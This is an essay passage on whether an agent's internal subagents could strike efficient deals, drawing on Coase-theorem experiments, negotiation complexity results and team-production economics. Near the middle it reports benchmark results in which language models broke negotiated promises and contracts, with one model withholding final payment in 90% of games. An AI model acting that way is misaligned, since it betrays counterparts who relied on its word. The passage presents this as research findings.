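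The result without side payments is the most relevant to subagents. A controller who can't receive anything in return has no selfish reason to give up $11 for $4, just as a subagent that favours reading has no reason to give up its free hour to one that favours exercise. The students could still appeal to fairness, but they didn't reach option 1.

### More people at the table

*Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1986) tested groups of up to twenty people. Some groups had one controller and others had several, and some members saw only their own payoffs. According to McAdams, the groups chose the outcome with the highest total payoff in 93% of 445 decisions. Groups of ten and twenty did so in 98%, although most economists would expect bargaining to get harder as more people have to agree. Limited information lowered the rate only from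 94% to 91%.

This is encouraging for an agent with many subagents, because it suggests that the number of parties alone needn't prevent a deal, provided that they can all see what there is to gain. But the experimenters gave the groups a short chart of every option and enforced whatever they signed. A person planning a career has no such chart and has to search for a good plan.

### Bargaining without faces

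Meeting in person may also have helped. McAdams notes that disagreement and costly delay are common in experiments where people bargain anonymously, even when both sides know they could gain by agreeing.

Backstrom and colleagues tested this directly with 192 students at Texas A&M University. Half bargained face to face and half by text chat. Both groups used charts like Hoffman and Spitzer's, and each student took part in ten decisions.

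| | Face to face | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient decisions | 433 of 480 (90%) | 323 of 480 (67%) |
| Controller's average gain over an equal split | $0.73 | $2.96 |

Both groups improved with practice. By the later rounds nearly all the face-to-face decisions were efficient, but the rate in chat levelled off at about 80%. The early face-to-face rounds were less efficient than those in Hoffman and Spitzer's 1985 study. When controllers had earned the role in a game, 15 of the first 24 decisions were efficient, compared with 21 of 22 in the earlier study.

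Selfishness alone can't explain the inefficient decisions in chat, because a selfish controller should accept any offer that pays more than their own best option on the chart. Suppose A is the controller and B suggests splitting the $14 equally. In person, A might agree so as not to seem greedy, but in chat A refuses and takes option 6, which leaves B with nothing. If B had let A have $12 of the $14, both would have gained. Backstrom and colleagues found that controllers in chat often rejected proposals and acted alone, and that efficiency rose as the other students learned to make less equal offers.

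Subagents presumably don't worry about seeming greedy, so the chat results may better predict how they would behave. If so, subagents would probably reach fewer deals at first, and a subagent with control would probably keep more of the gains.

### Tokens and mugs

In the experiments with charts, people bargained over money. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) examines what happens when people trade things they might want to keep.

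One experiment began with tokens. The experimenters told each of 44 students how much they would pay that student for a token, and the amount varied between students. They then gave tokens to a random half of the students, who could sell them to the other half. About half of the tokens should have gone to students who valued them less than someone else did, so one would expect 11 of the 22 tokens to change hands. In three rounds, the students made 12, 11 and 10 trades.

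The researchers then gave half of the students a coffee mug. The rules were the same, so one would again expect about 11 trades, but none of the four rounds had more than four. In another experiment, the median owner wanted at least $5.75 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25.

The token trades measure transaction costs independently of the mug trades. If the students had found it hard to understand the market or complete a sale, they would also have traded too few tokens. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that transaction costs couldn't explain the shortage of mug trades. They used the term "endowment effect" for people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and attributed it to loss aversion, the tendency for losing something to matter more to people than gaining it.

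Owners were richer than buyers because they had just received a free mug, but this explained very little of the gap between their prices. To test it, the researchers added a group of "choosers", who could have either a mug or a sum of money. Owners faced the same choice, since they too would go home with either a mug or the money. The median owner wanted at least $7.12, while the median chooser preferred the money once it exceeded $3.12, which was close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay.

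If the owners really value their mugs more, leaving the mugs where they are may be efficient, so the experiment is evidence mainly against the invariance claim.

### A veto on giving up the mug

The endowment effect resembles the result of the veto rule in Wentworth's pizza committee. Suppose a person has two subagents, one valuing a mug at $5.75 and the other at $2.25, and each can veto any trade. At a price of $4, the person would neither sell a mug they own nor buy one if they had none, because the first subagent would veto the sale and the second would veto the purchase.

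Raising the offer for the mug to $4.50 doesn't change the person's choice, so their preferences are strongly incomplete in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, and the subagents could gain from a contract. Suppose the person can sell the mug for $5 today and buy it back for $3 tomorrow. The first subagent vetoes the sale and the second vetoes the purchase. If they agreed to accept both trades, the person would end up with the mug and an extra $2, and both subagents would be better off.

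The choosers fit this model less well, because they valued the mug almost exactly as buyers did. Someone who has neither the mug nor the money has no status quo to protect, so each subagent should have some influence, and one might expect choosers to value the mug about halfway between owners and buyers. Owning the mug seems to have created the attachment, rather than giving a veto to a subagent that had valued the mug highly all along.

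### Practice and experience

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between buying and selling prices might come from how researchers asked people for their prices. In ordinary haggling, it makes sense for sellers to ask for more than the least they would accept, and people may do this out of habit even when the rules make it pointless. When Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing method in detail, gave people paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, they found no significant gap for mugs.

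Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and again found no gap for mugs, but found one for lottery tickets, even though people received the same training. Confusion may therefore explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

In a 2003 study, John List looked at trading experience instead of instructions. He gave dealers and other visitors at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 45% of the dealers did, but only about 23% of the other visitors. Among those visitors, the ones who traded more often showed less attachment to what they had.

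Dealers make their living from pairs of trades like selling the mug for $5 and buying it back for $3, so a dealer who refused to part with stock would go out of business. List's result therefore fits Soares's view that capable parties find ways to take such gains, although people who are less attached to their possessions may also be more likely to become dealers. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard dealt with this problem in 2010 by requiring some people to trade in practice rounds. Those people later traded about as often as they would if ownership had no effect, while people who could choose whether to trade in the practice rounds remained reluctant to trade.

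If subagents learn in the same way, an agent might have to make some trades before its subagents stop blocking them. People would then probably be more coherent about things they trade often, such as hours of work, than about things they have never had to give up.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that initial rights matter. If employers and workers could bargain freely, making employers liable for injuries would change wages but not the number of accidents. Medema cites several studies in which changes to liability rules affected how often accidents happened and how serious they were. The effects varied across industries with the costs of supervision and accident prevention, as one would expect if transaction costs were responsible.

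### When no division is stable

Hoffman and Spitzer's groups with a single controller couldn't have had an empty core. If the controller kept all the money, no coalition could improve on that division, because none could choose an option without the controller. So we can't tell from these groups' high rates of efficiency what happens when any two parties can abandon the third.

In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (2009), Aivazian, Callen and McCracken had people bargain in groups of three. They reported inefficient outcomes and cycling when the core was empty, which supports Aivazian and Callen's earlier argument about the two factories and the laundry.

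### AI agents that write their own contracts

Experiments on AI agents make it easier to change one condition at a time, such as whether promises are binding. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced CT-Bench, a test in which two copies of the same language model play a board game. Each player has to cross a grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the same colour to enter each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also gets two green chips for the start and goal squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. Each player is told to maximise its own score.

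Both players could finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, neither could on another 20, and only the red player could on the other 40. In the main version, players couldn't swap chips directly. They could only promise to use their own chips for some of each other's moves, and they were free to break the promise.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. One type listed which squares each player would pay for, and a program carried it out. Another set out the same kind of deal in ordinary language, and a separate model judged whether each move fell under it. In the third type, players promised each other a share of the points they would earn by finishing.

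| Contract | Both players finish | Share of the highest possible joint score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 57% | 75% |
| Points | 62% | 78% |

These are averages over six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3), which differed a great deal. Without a contract, both copies of Llama 4 Maverick finished 95% of the time, and a coded contract made no real difference. Both copies of the smaller Qwen model finished only 26% of the time without a contract and 68% with one. This model broke 94% of its promises to pay for moves, so it had the most to gain from a contract it couldn't break.

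In another version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other. In this version, coded contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished only slightly, from 65% to 71%, as we would expect if the contracts helped mainly by making promises binding.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, the contracts in ordinary language lowered the share of games in which both finished from 61% to 46%. Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player. The players needed further deals to cover the rest, but they often turned down offers, saying they already had a contract. An incomplete agreement can thus be worse than none if it discourages the parties from seeking further deals.

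The models also missed gains on the uneven boards. Suppose the red player can finish alone with 70 points, while the blue player needs help with one red square. If red helps and blue pays for two of red's moves in return, red finishes with 75 points and blue with 65 instead of 0. In games without contracts, no model left both players better off than if they had played alone. With coded contracts, both players were better off on 6% of the uneven boards. To find such a deal, red has to notice that blue's payment would make a different route, over blue squares, cheaper.

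Red usually helped anyway and got nothing in return. Coded contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% on the uneven boards, while red's average barely changed. In about half of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although red needed no help. The pattern resembles the equal splits among Hoffman and Spitzer's students, and some of the models gave similar reasons. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its negotiations.

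All six models were well behind the best available in 2026, and most played each board only once under each condition. Stronger models might find more of the deals these models missed.

### Good at agreeing, less good at keeping to it

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested three newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. A model playing a customer negotiated a contract for several weeks of meals with a model playing a caterer. In the harder settings, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing.

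A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of efficiency. The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of those deals left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a contract. When outcomes didn't depend on chance, the deals were fairly efficient, and some were as good as any that fully honest negotiators could have reached. But in one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached deals that were good for both sides on average.

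A simple program did better than the models. It asked for a lot at first, lowered its demands as the deadline approached, and accepted any offer that met its current target. It didn't reveal its private information, so hidden information alone can't explain why the models failed. Another weakness of the models was that they never added clauses for unexpected events, such as a smaller payment after a short delivery, on their own. They added such clauses when the researchers told them to, but this hardly made the contracts more reliable.

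In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the contracts themselves and paired each model with a program that kept its side of the deal as long as the model did. Nothing forced the model to comply. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As caterers, the models broke it in 16% to 42% of games. They broke it about as often when it was easy to keep, so bad luck or impossible terms don't fully explain the breaches.

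By breaking contracts, GPT-5.6-Sol earned about 6% more as a customer than a program that always complied in the same circumstances. Like the woman who watches a film on the last night of her plan, it had an incentive to break the contract because no later cooperation depended on its behavior. Forbidding breaches, or telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%.

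### From separate parties to parts of one agent

The experimenters supplied most of what the Coase theorem assumes. The students Hoffman and Spitzer studied had money to pay each other, a clear rule about who was in charge, and someone to enforce their agreements. Subagents may have none of these, so there is no reason to expect them to reach efficient deals 90% of the time. The comparisons between conditions are a better guide to how subagents would behave. Efficient choices disappeared when Harrison and McKee took away side payments, and language models did better in CT-Bench when a program enforced their promises. Both changes would probably affect subagents too, for the same reasons.

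The parties in these experiments were also more capable than most subagents. A student can read a chart, work out what the other student wants and propose a price, but a craving for cigarettes can do none of this, so it might miss a deal that two students would find quickly. The modules of an AI system are a more plausible comparison, particularly if each is a language model. In CT-Bench, the two players were copies of one model with different goals, much like two subagents that share a brain. They still missed deals, even though they had the same abilities and habits of thought.

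Subagents may be able to observe each other's needs more easily than strangers can, but this openness can affect who benefits from a deal. In CT-Bench, the stronger player on the uneven boards negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's positions, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

The endowment effect is the most direct evidence about a single mind, because it concerns how one person ranks a mug against money. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a single set of preferences that changes with ownership explains it at least as well as two subagents with vetoes do.

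An engineer could run Harrison and McKee's comparison inside a machine by giving its modules different goals and a budget of computing time. The engineer could let them compensate each other with that time in some runs but not in others, and count how often they chose the plan with the highest total value. Qi and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they removed the auctions from their market of language models, but their agents all served one goal.

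## What it costs to find and negotiate a deal

Hoffman and Spitzer's students picked from a chart that listed every option, but subagents usually have to find a good deal before they can agree to it. They may miss it even if talking is free. Suppose exercise, study and friendship are three subagents, and each controls one free part of a person's day. Each can use only one part, and they value the parts as follows.

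| Subagent | Controls now | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Evening | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Study | Morning | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Friendship | Afternoon | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No swap between two subagents helps both. If exercise and study swap, exercise gains 1 and study loses 1, and the other two swaps also help one side and hurt the other. Payments don't help, because the winner gains no more than the loser loses. But if exercise takes the morning, study the afternoon and friendship the evening, each goes from 2 to 3, an arrangement that subagents will never reach if they negotiate only in pairs.

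### How fast the possibilities grow

With three subagents and three parts of the day, every possibility is easy to check. But n parties can divide m resources in nᵐ ways, as Dunne and Chevaleyre note in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*, because each resource can go to any party. A deal is a move from the current division to another, so there are nᵐ − 1 possible deals. The table compares this number with the number of simple deals, assuming the parties start with equal numbers of resources.

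| Parties and resources | Ways to hand over one item | One-for-one swaps | All possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 26 |
| 5 and 10 | 40 | 40 | 9,765,624 |
| 5 and 20 | 80 | 160 | About 95 trillion |

A computer that checked a million deals per second would take about three years to check the deals in the last row. With 30 resources, it would take about 30 million years. A good search method can skip most of the possibilities, but parties that can't check every deal need some other reason to believe they have found the best one.

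### Simple deals and dead ends

Agents can shorten the search by considering only simple deals. In 1998, the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm classified the deals that software agents could make when reallocating tasks. One agent might hand over a single task or a cluster of tasks, two agents might swap one task each, or several agents might pass tasks around, as in the rotation above. Sandholm showed that agents restricted to any one of these types can get stuck before reaching the best allocation.

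*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two agents that can pay each other. In terms of subagents, suppose music controls both free hours on a Saturday and painting wants them.

| Subagent | First hour only | Second hour only | Both hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Painting | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Painting can't buy one hour at a time, because it would gain only 3 while music would lose 4 or 5, depending on the hour. But painting can buy both hours together for 7.5, which leaves each subagent 0.5 better off. Single-hour trades fail because two hours together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, perhaps since setting up takes a while.

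Sandholm's remedy was to allow deals that combine all the types. Endriss and colleagues prove that if the parties can pay each other and propose any deal, every sequence of acceptable deals ends at the allocation with the highest total value. Payments cancel out across the group, so a deal can benefit everyone involved only if it raises the total. The total can't rise forever, because the number of allocations is finite. And as long as it is below the maximum, the parties can make another acceptable deal by moving straight to the best allocation and sharing the gain.

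So making the wrong deals early on can't stop the parties from reaching the best allocation, and they benefit from every deal even if they run out of time before getting there. But the theorem assumes that they recognise every acceptable deal and that nobody spoils one by bluffing. Vidal points out in *Task Allocation Search* that with unrestricted deals the best allocation is always one step away, but that the difficulty is knowing which step to take.

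Endriss and colleagues also show that no simpler set of deals is always enough. For any deal that doesn't split into separate deals between different parties, they construct preferences and a starting allocation for which that deal leads to the highest total and no other deal raises the total at all. This is possible even if no party ever prefers having fewer resources, or if each party regards every bundle of resources as either good or bad.

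Without payments, a similar theorem holds if the parties also accept deals that leave them no worse off. They reach an efficient allocation, though not necessarily the one with the highest total, and they may again need a deal of any complexity to get there. These theorems show that difficult cases exist, but not how often subagents would face them.

### Predicting where simple deals lead

Sometimes simple deals do reach a better allocation, but it can be very hard to tell in advance whether they will. In 2005, Paul Dunne, Michael Wooldridge and Michael Laurence proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a sequence of one-item deals can lead from a given allocation to a given better one while raising the total value at every step. This is true even with only two parties, neither of which ever objects to having more.

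NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a timetable satisfies a long list of constraints, even if finding the timetable took months. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

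Dunne and Chevaleyre later proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Some standard planning problems in artificial intelligence are equally hard. One source of difficulty is that the sequence of deals can be very long. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, constructs cases in which the number of deals needed grows exponentially with the number of resources.

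Dunne shows that a reallocation that four parties could make in a single deal may take exponentially many deals if at most three can join each one, and may be impossible if they can deal only in pairs. An agent whose subagents can all meet at once may therefore need much less negotiation, although the subagents would have more possible deals to consider.

Subagents can trade without solving this problem, by making whatever acceptable deals they notice and stopping when they find no more. The hardness result matters more to an engineer who wants to know beforehand whether the parts of a machine will reach a particular arrangement. It is also a worst-case result, so a particular set of subagents may be much easier to predict.

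### Telling each other what they want

Subagents may also have to communicate their preferences, which can limit their ability to find a deal even if they have unlimited computing power. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) studies parties that want to find the allocation of indivisible items with the highest total value, when each party knows only its own values. With L items, there are 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, and a party may value each one differently. For 30 items, a complete description of one party's preferences takes more than a billion numbers.

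Even a clever series of questions may not make most of these numbers unnecessary, as the Saturday hours show. Suppose music has the same values as before but now shares the hours with study, which values the first hour at 4, the second at 5 and both together at 7.

| Music gets | Study gets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both hours | Nothing | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| First hour | Second hour | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Second hour | First hour | 3 + 4 = 7 |
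| Nothing | Both hours | 0 + 7 = 7 |

All four divisions are tied. The second row would be best if music valued the first hour at 2.5 instead of 2, and the third would be best if it valued the second hour at 3.5 instead of 3. So nobody can be sure which division is best without learning music's value for every bundle. With two hours there are only three bundles, but each extra hour roughly doubles the number.

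Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure that is sure to find the best allocation must also reveal prices at which each party would choose its own share. In general, the procedure must reveal a separate price for every bundle. This is true even if all parties are honest, so better incentives wouldn't help, and even if somebody already knows the best allocation and only has to prove it to the others.

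Settling for less than the best often doesn't help either. Two parties can always secure at least half of the highest possible total by each stating how much they value the whole set and giving everything to whoever values it more. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing a better result than this takes a number of messages that grows exponentially with the number of items. For some probability distributions over the parties' values, even doing better on average takes that many.

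The theorem equates efficiency with the highest total value, which makes sense when winners can compensate losers, so it applies less directly to subagents that have no currency. Without compensation, an agent can be efficient with no internal messages if one subagent decides everything and always wants more. The subagents need to communicate only if the agent has to balance their interests.

### Cheap trades that depend on the order

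Robert Axtell defended decentralised trade in *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005). Economists often picture a market as an auctioneer who finds one set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. The time needed to compute those prices can grow exponentially with the size of the economy. Axtell compared this with a process in which small groups of traders meet, make any exchange that benefits them all, and move on. The number of exchanges needed grows much more slowly, so the process remains feasible in large economies.

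The drawback of this speed is that the result depends on who meets whom. Suppose now that exercise has the evening but would prefer either the morning or the afternoon. Study has the morning, friendship has the afternoon, and both want the evening most. If study reaches exercise first, they swap, and study keeps the evening because it has nothing better to trade for. If friendship reaches exercise first, friendship keeps the evening. Both results are efficient, but they give the person different daily routines.

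The invariance claim can also fail because of the order in which subagents trade. Two people with the same subagents and initial entitlements could end up with different priorities if their subagents traded in a different order. Each person might then be coherent, but an observer who knew what all the subagents wanted still couldn't predict what either would do.

Axtell's conclusion doesn't contradict Nisan and Segal's, because they make different assumptions about goods and preferences and aim at different outcomes.

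| Result | What the parties trade | Preferences | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endriss and colleagues, general case | Indivisible items | Any | Parties may need a deal of any complexity |
| Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence | Indivisible items | Any that a short program can compute | Hard to tell where one-item deals lead |
| Nisan and Segal, general case | Indivisible items | Private, and more is never worse | The highest total can take exponentially many messages |
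| Axtell | Divisible goods | Smooth, with a taste for mixtures | Local trade is cheap, but its result depends on the order |

Time and attention are divisible, so Axtell's assumptions fit many everyday conflicts between subagents. They fit large commitments less well, because a person can't partly emigrate, and half of a medical degree is worth less than half as much as a whole one.

### Paying before the talks begin

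A small cost can stop a deal even if everyone knows what the deal would be. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two parties together, but each has to spend 3 on preparation before they can talk. The deal would still produce a net gain of 4. But if one party has a weak bargaining position and expects only 2 of the 10, it expects to lose 1 overall, so it doesn't prepare and the deal doesn't happen.

| | Share of the deal | Preparation | Net result |
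|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Weaker party | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Together | 10 | 6 | +4 |

The weaker party does better by staying away, so both parties lose the net gain of 4. It can't recover its costs by asking for a bigger share during the talks, because it has already spent the money and accepting 2 is better than walking out. Even preparation costs that are tiny compared with the gain can prevent a deal. If a deal is worth 1,000 and one party expects only 10 of it, a cost of 11 each keeps that party away, and the two lose a net gain of 978.

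The stronger party could contribute 1.5 to the other's preparation, which would leave them with 3.5 and 0.5. But Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli pointed out in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2006) that the parties would have to negotiate such a contribution too. That negotiation needs its own preparation, so the original problem comes back one stage earlier.

Dahlman worried that whatever exists looks optimal once we count transaction costs, but the outcome in this example is inefficient even after we subtract the full cost of preparing for the deal. Counting the cost of arranging the contribution as another transaction cost would save the theorem only by making it trivial again.

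The parts of one agent may avoid this problem if they share the cost of preparation. When a person spends an hour thinking about whether to change careers, the hour comes out of the whole person's day. A person who compared the total gain of 10 with the total cost of 6 would go ahead. But then something in the person has to decide to spend the hour even though one subagent expects to lose by it, which looks more like central planning than bargaining.

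### Ways around the search

Real preferences have structure, and this is the most direct reply to the hardness results. Endriss and colleagues prove that if everyone values a bundle at exactly the sum of its parts, one-item deals with payments always reach the highest total value. If combining resources adds extra value only within small groups, the parties never need a deal that involves more resources than the largest group contains. For example, if Saturday's two hours affect each other's value but not the value of Sunday's hours, the parties never need to trade more than two hours in one deal.

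Nisan and Segal give a similar exception for gross substitutes, preferences where a higher price for one item never makes a party want less of another. One price per item is then enough, and the number of messages grows only as a power of the number of items. But if we assume only that an item adds less value the more a party already has, finding the best allocation can again take exponentially many messages.

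Settling for an approximate optimum can greatly reduce the communication needed. Suppose the items are identical hours, so the parties care only about how many they get. Finding the exact optimum may still require communicating one number for every possible quantity. But the number of bits needed to get within a fixed percentage of it grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, so going from a thousand hours to a million roughly doubles the communication. A person dividing time between work and family can therefore find a good compromise quickly if only the number of hours matters, but not necessarily if it also matters which hours they are.

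A habit lets subagents reuse the result of one search many times, much as a lasting contract saves the parties from signing a new one for each exchange. Once the subagents for exercise, study and friendship have found a rotation that works, they don't have to search again as long as their circumstances stay the same. But the habit may continue after those circumstances change. If the gym stops opening in the morning, someone has to notice that the old deal is no longer a good one and start searching again.

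In a machine, training can do much of the searching before the system makes its first real decision. It might settle something like the pizza contract in advance, so that the parts follow its terms without negotiating. Gradient training has an advantage over subagents that trade in pairs, because each step adjusts all parts of a network at once. Suppose exercise, study and friendship could each pass on a tenth of their part of the day, and that a tenth of a part is worth a tenth as much as the whole part. Each would gain 0.1, so training on any weighted sum of their values could find the rotation through small steps.

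The Saturday hours are harder. If painting has to get both hours before the change is worthwhile, the first small steps lower the total, and training may never take them. It could get stuck for the same reason that one-item deals do. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting from many different points or adding randomness, but both methods take more computation. Training also settles only the conflicts it covers. When a new conflict comes up, the system has to search for a deal while it is running or go without one.

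### Would cheaper AI negotiation help?

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, predict that AI agents acting for people and companies will dramatically reduce transaction costs. These costs are often for human labour, and software could do the same work very cheaply. It could also request many quotes at once and bargain for as long as the computing time is worth it. Shahidi and colleagues imagine, for example, agents that start negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026.

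They also expect AI agents to make better market rules practical. For example, economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The method requires each side to rank its options, which is tedious when there are thousands. An AI agent could infer a ranking from a description in ordinary language, or from behavior, such as a house hunter spending longer looking at homes with large windows.

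Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about the overall effect. If applying for jobs takes almost no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose. Sellers may disguise their prices to confuse shopping agents. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same product by making search easy, but this largely didn't happen. Wyse and colleagues describe the singularity as speculation and found that language models missed valuable deals even on a small board.

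An AI agent also has to know what its owner wants. This is fairly easy when the owner is selling a house, because sellers care mostly about price and speed. A buyer may care about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things, including some they have never put into words. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population to find people good partners. Each clone represents its person with small errors. If enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the clones' search.

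For parts of one system, the prediction is most plausible where the main obstacle is the time and computing power that messages and calculations take. Faster hardware would let subagents compare more plans, and modules that share memory don't need to search for partners. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might read each other's source code and make their own behaviour depend on it. In theory, this can support cooperation even between agents that meet only once. Modules of one machine could use the same method to make promises that they can't secretly break.

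Making each calculation faster doesn't change how quickly the number of possible deals grows. With five subagents, each extra resource multiplies the number of allocations by five, so a machine that checks every allocation can handle only eight more resources in the same time if it becomes a million times faster. Better search methods could help much more when preferences have structure, so progress depends at least as much on what the subagents want as on how fast they can communicate.

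Misunderstandings also matter inside an agent. One module may easily understand another that stores its values in a readable form. But a person trying to work out what a craving is really for has to guess, more like the house buyer, and thinking faster won't help much if the guess is wrong.

Proposals that are easy to make can also cause congestion within a system. If every module can suggest a hundred new deals per second, something has to evaluate them, just as bidders in an internal auction have to assess the situation before each step. A designer could limit the number of proposals or charge modules for making them. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to adopt similar charges, which would deliberately restore some of the transaction costs that AI agents had removed.

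## Whether each component's contribution can be measured

After subagents make a deal, they still need to know whether each of them is keeping to it. This is hard when the deal rewards individual contributions that they can't tell apart. Suppose one subagent wants a person to write a good book, another wants the book to sell, and they agree that whichever contributes more may choose the next project. Both influence every page, so they can't tell from the reviews or sales figures which of them contributed more.

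### Two people and a truck

In 1972, Alchian and Demsetz built a theory of the firm on the difficulty of measuring each person's contribution. In their best-known example, two people lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can weigh the cargo, but nobody can tell from the weight how hard each person lifted. Economists call this team production. If the two split the pay equally, a person who eases off gets the full benefit of working less but bears only half of the lost earnings, so both have a reason to shirk.

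A third person could monitor the lifters, but monitoring takes effort, which is one of the measurement costs Barzel described, and the monitor might also shirk. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to let the monitor keep whatever is left after paying the lifters. Suppose the two lifters earn $100 a day each, and careful supervision raises the day's income from $250 to $300. The monitor's income then doubles from $50 to $100. The monitor also needs the power to replace the lifters or change their pay, because otherwise catching a shirker would achieve nothing.

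### Why sharing the output isn't enough

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström asked whether a team could do without a monitor if it divided its output cleverly enough. Suppose two components choose efforts e₁ and e₂ and together produce e₁ + e₂. Each component's effort lowers its own payoff by half the square of that effort, so an effort of 1 lowers it by 0.5.

An extra unit of effort always adds 1 to output, while its cost rises with the effort already made and reaches 1 when effort is 1. Both efficient efforts are therefore 1. Output is then 2, total cost is 1, and the surplus is 1.

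If the components split the output equally, each gets half of what its extra effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. Output is then 1, the costs of effort total 0.25, and the surplus is 0.75. The table gives one component's payoff: half the output, minus the cost of its own effort.

| Its own effort | Partner's effort is 1 | Partner's effort is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

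A component gains 0.125 by choosing the lower effort, whatever its partner does. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further, to about 0.69 if one component gets three quarters of the output and the other a quarter. Larger teams lose a greater fraction of the possible surplus. Ten components that share equally choose efforts of 0.1 each and produce a surplus of 0.95, of a possible 5.

Holmström proved that more elaborate rules, including ones with bonuses and fines, also fail if pay depends only on total output and the members always share exactly what they produce. Border (2004) gives the full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes named after Holmström's paper. In the example, suppose both components choose an effort of 1, and one considers cutting its effort to 0.9. That would save it 0.095 and reduce output by 0.1. To deter it, the rule must cut its pay by at least 0.095. But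 because pay depends only on total output, the rule must cut both components' pay by that much, or 0.19 in total. Output falls by only 0.1, so 0.09 would be left unshared, which breaks the requirement that the members share everything they produce.

The theorem is consistent with Coase. If the components could observe each other's effort without a transaction cost, they would agree on an effort of 1 each. The transaction cost of measuring effort prevents that agreement. In the example, monitoring is worthwhile if its transaction cost is less than 0.25 for the two components or 4.05 for a team of ten.

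### An outsider who takes what is left

Holmström's remedy dropped the requirement that members share all the output. Suppose an outsider pays each component 0.8 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, and keeps the rest.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose effort 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Component 1 cuts its effort to 0.9 | −0.405 | −0.5 | 1.9 |

Neither component now gains by slacking while the other works. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, the outsider doesn't have to watch anyone. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that shareholders can play this role even if they do no monitoring. But both components doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if one does nothing, the other would have to choose an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.8.

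The outsider also does far better when the team narrowly fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that this gives the outsider a reason to sabotage the team. In the example, the outsider could bribe component 1 with a payment of 1 to cut its effort to 0.9. Component 1 would end up with 0.595 instead of 0.3, and the outsider with 0.9 instead of 0.4, while component 2 would lose 0.5. Eswaran and Kotwal suggest that this is why firms use such schemes less than supervision, even though supervision costs more.

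The same thing could happen within a person. Suppose the subagents for work and exercise agree that if they miss a joint target for the week, the person will spend the weekend watching television. A subagent that likes television then has a reason to make them miss the target.

Repetition is another way around the theorem. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that it can restore efficient effort, much as it can make a bargain between successive selves enforce itself. In the example, a component that slacks gains 0.125 today but loses 0.125 in every later period if its partner then slacks too. Slacking therefore brings no net gain if the component values each period's payoff at least half as much as the previous period's. Repetition works less well if luck affects output, because bad luck then looks like shirking.

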